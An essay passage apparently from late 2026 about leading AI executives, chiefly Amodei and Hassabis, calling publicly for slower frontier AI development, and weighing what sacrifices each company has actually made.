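On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how quickly they make models more capable, so that work on the risks can keep up. He was not asking them to stop, and he expected that progress would "still seem fast". He had long hoped that Anthropic could make rivals compete on safety by being careful and succeeding in business, but he conceded in the essay that this was no longer enough. Hassabis had already concluded something similar about DeepMind.

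Musk and Altman agreed with him within hours. Hassabis joined them that evening, writing that the details needed work but "the direction is correct" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Three men whose rivalry had helped start the race, and a fourth whose company came out of it, were now saying publicly that it was going too fast. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call was just a bid for rules to protect them from competitors.

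Amodei also admitted that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. Hassabis's plan for a single project had the same weakness, and DeepMind lost its lead to companies that its success had spurred to compete.

Four days after Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays and research about AGI. Its directors are Hassabis, senior Google executive James Manyika, and Legg, who is also its managing editor. The institute's opening essay warned of losing control of future systems that improve themselves, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Legg, who had predicted an arms race fifteen years earlier, told the Financial Times that capabilities must not advance faster than safety controls, but called Amodei's proposal only "worth considering".

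The institute could help if it lets researchers publish findings that are unwelcome to Google. It says its authors do not speak for Google and promises that they will sometimes disagree. But two of its three directors are the DeepMind founders who stayed at Google, and it has no power over Google's decisions, which makes it more like a journal than the ethics board those founders asked for in 2014.

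The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. On 30 November, Hassabis backed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Suleyman said that week there was "no path forward without regulation". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, note that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. Founders can't pass laws, so they don't deserve all the blame for that.

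What they give up is a better test of whether they are making amends. Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by six weeks, VandeHei and Allen report, and Altman postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public, saying that the company had too much safety work to do. Both sacrifices may prove small, but the companies made them before any law required it. Hassabis gave up very little by making his endorsements, which came weeks after Pichai had told staff that Google must speed up. He may be arguing for restraint inside Google, where outsiders can't see it. If so, he could show it by asking Google to publish the 2014 agreement, to delay a model even though that would hurt its business, or to give outside inspectors the power to stop one. Rotblat couldn't make such requests because he had nothing left to bargain with. Hassabis chose to stay so that he would have influence, and he now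 has a duty to use it when Google would prefer that he didn't.
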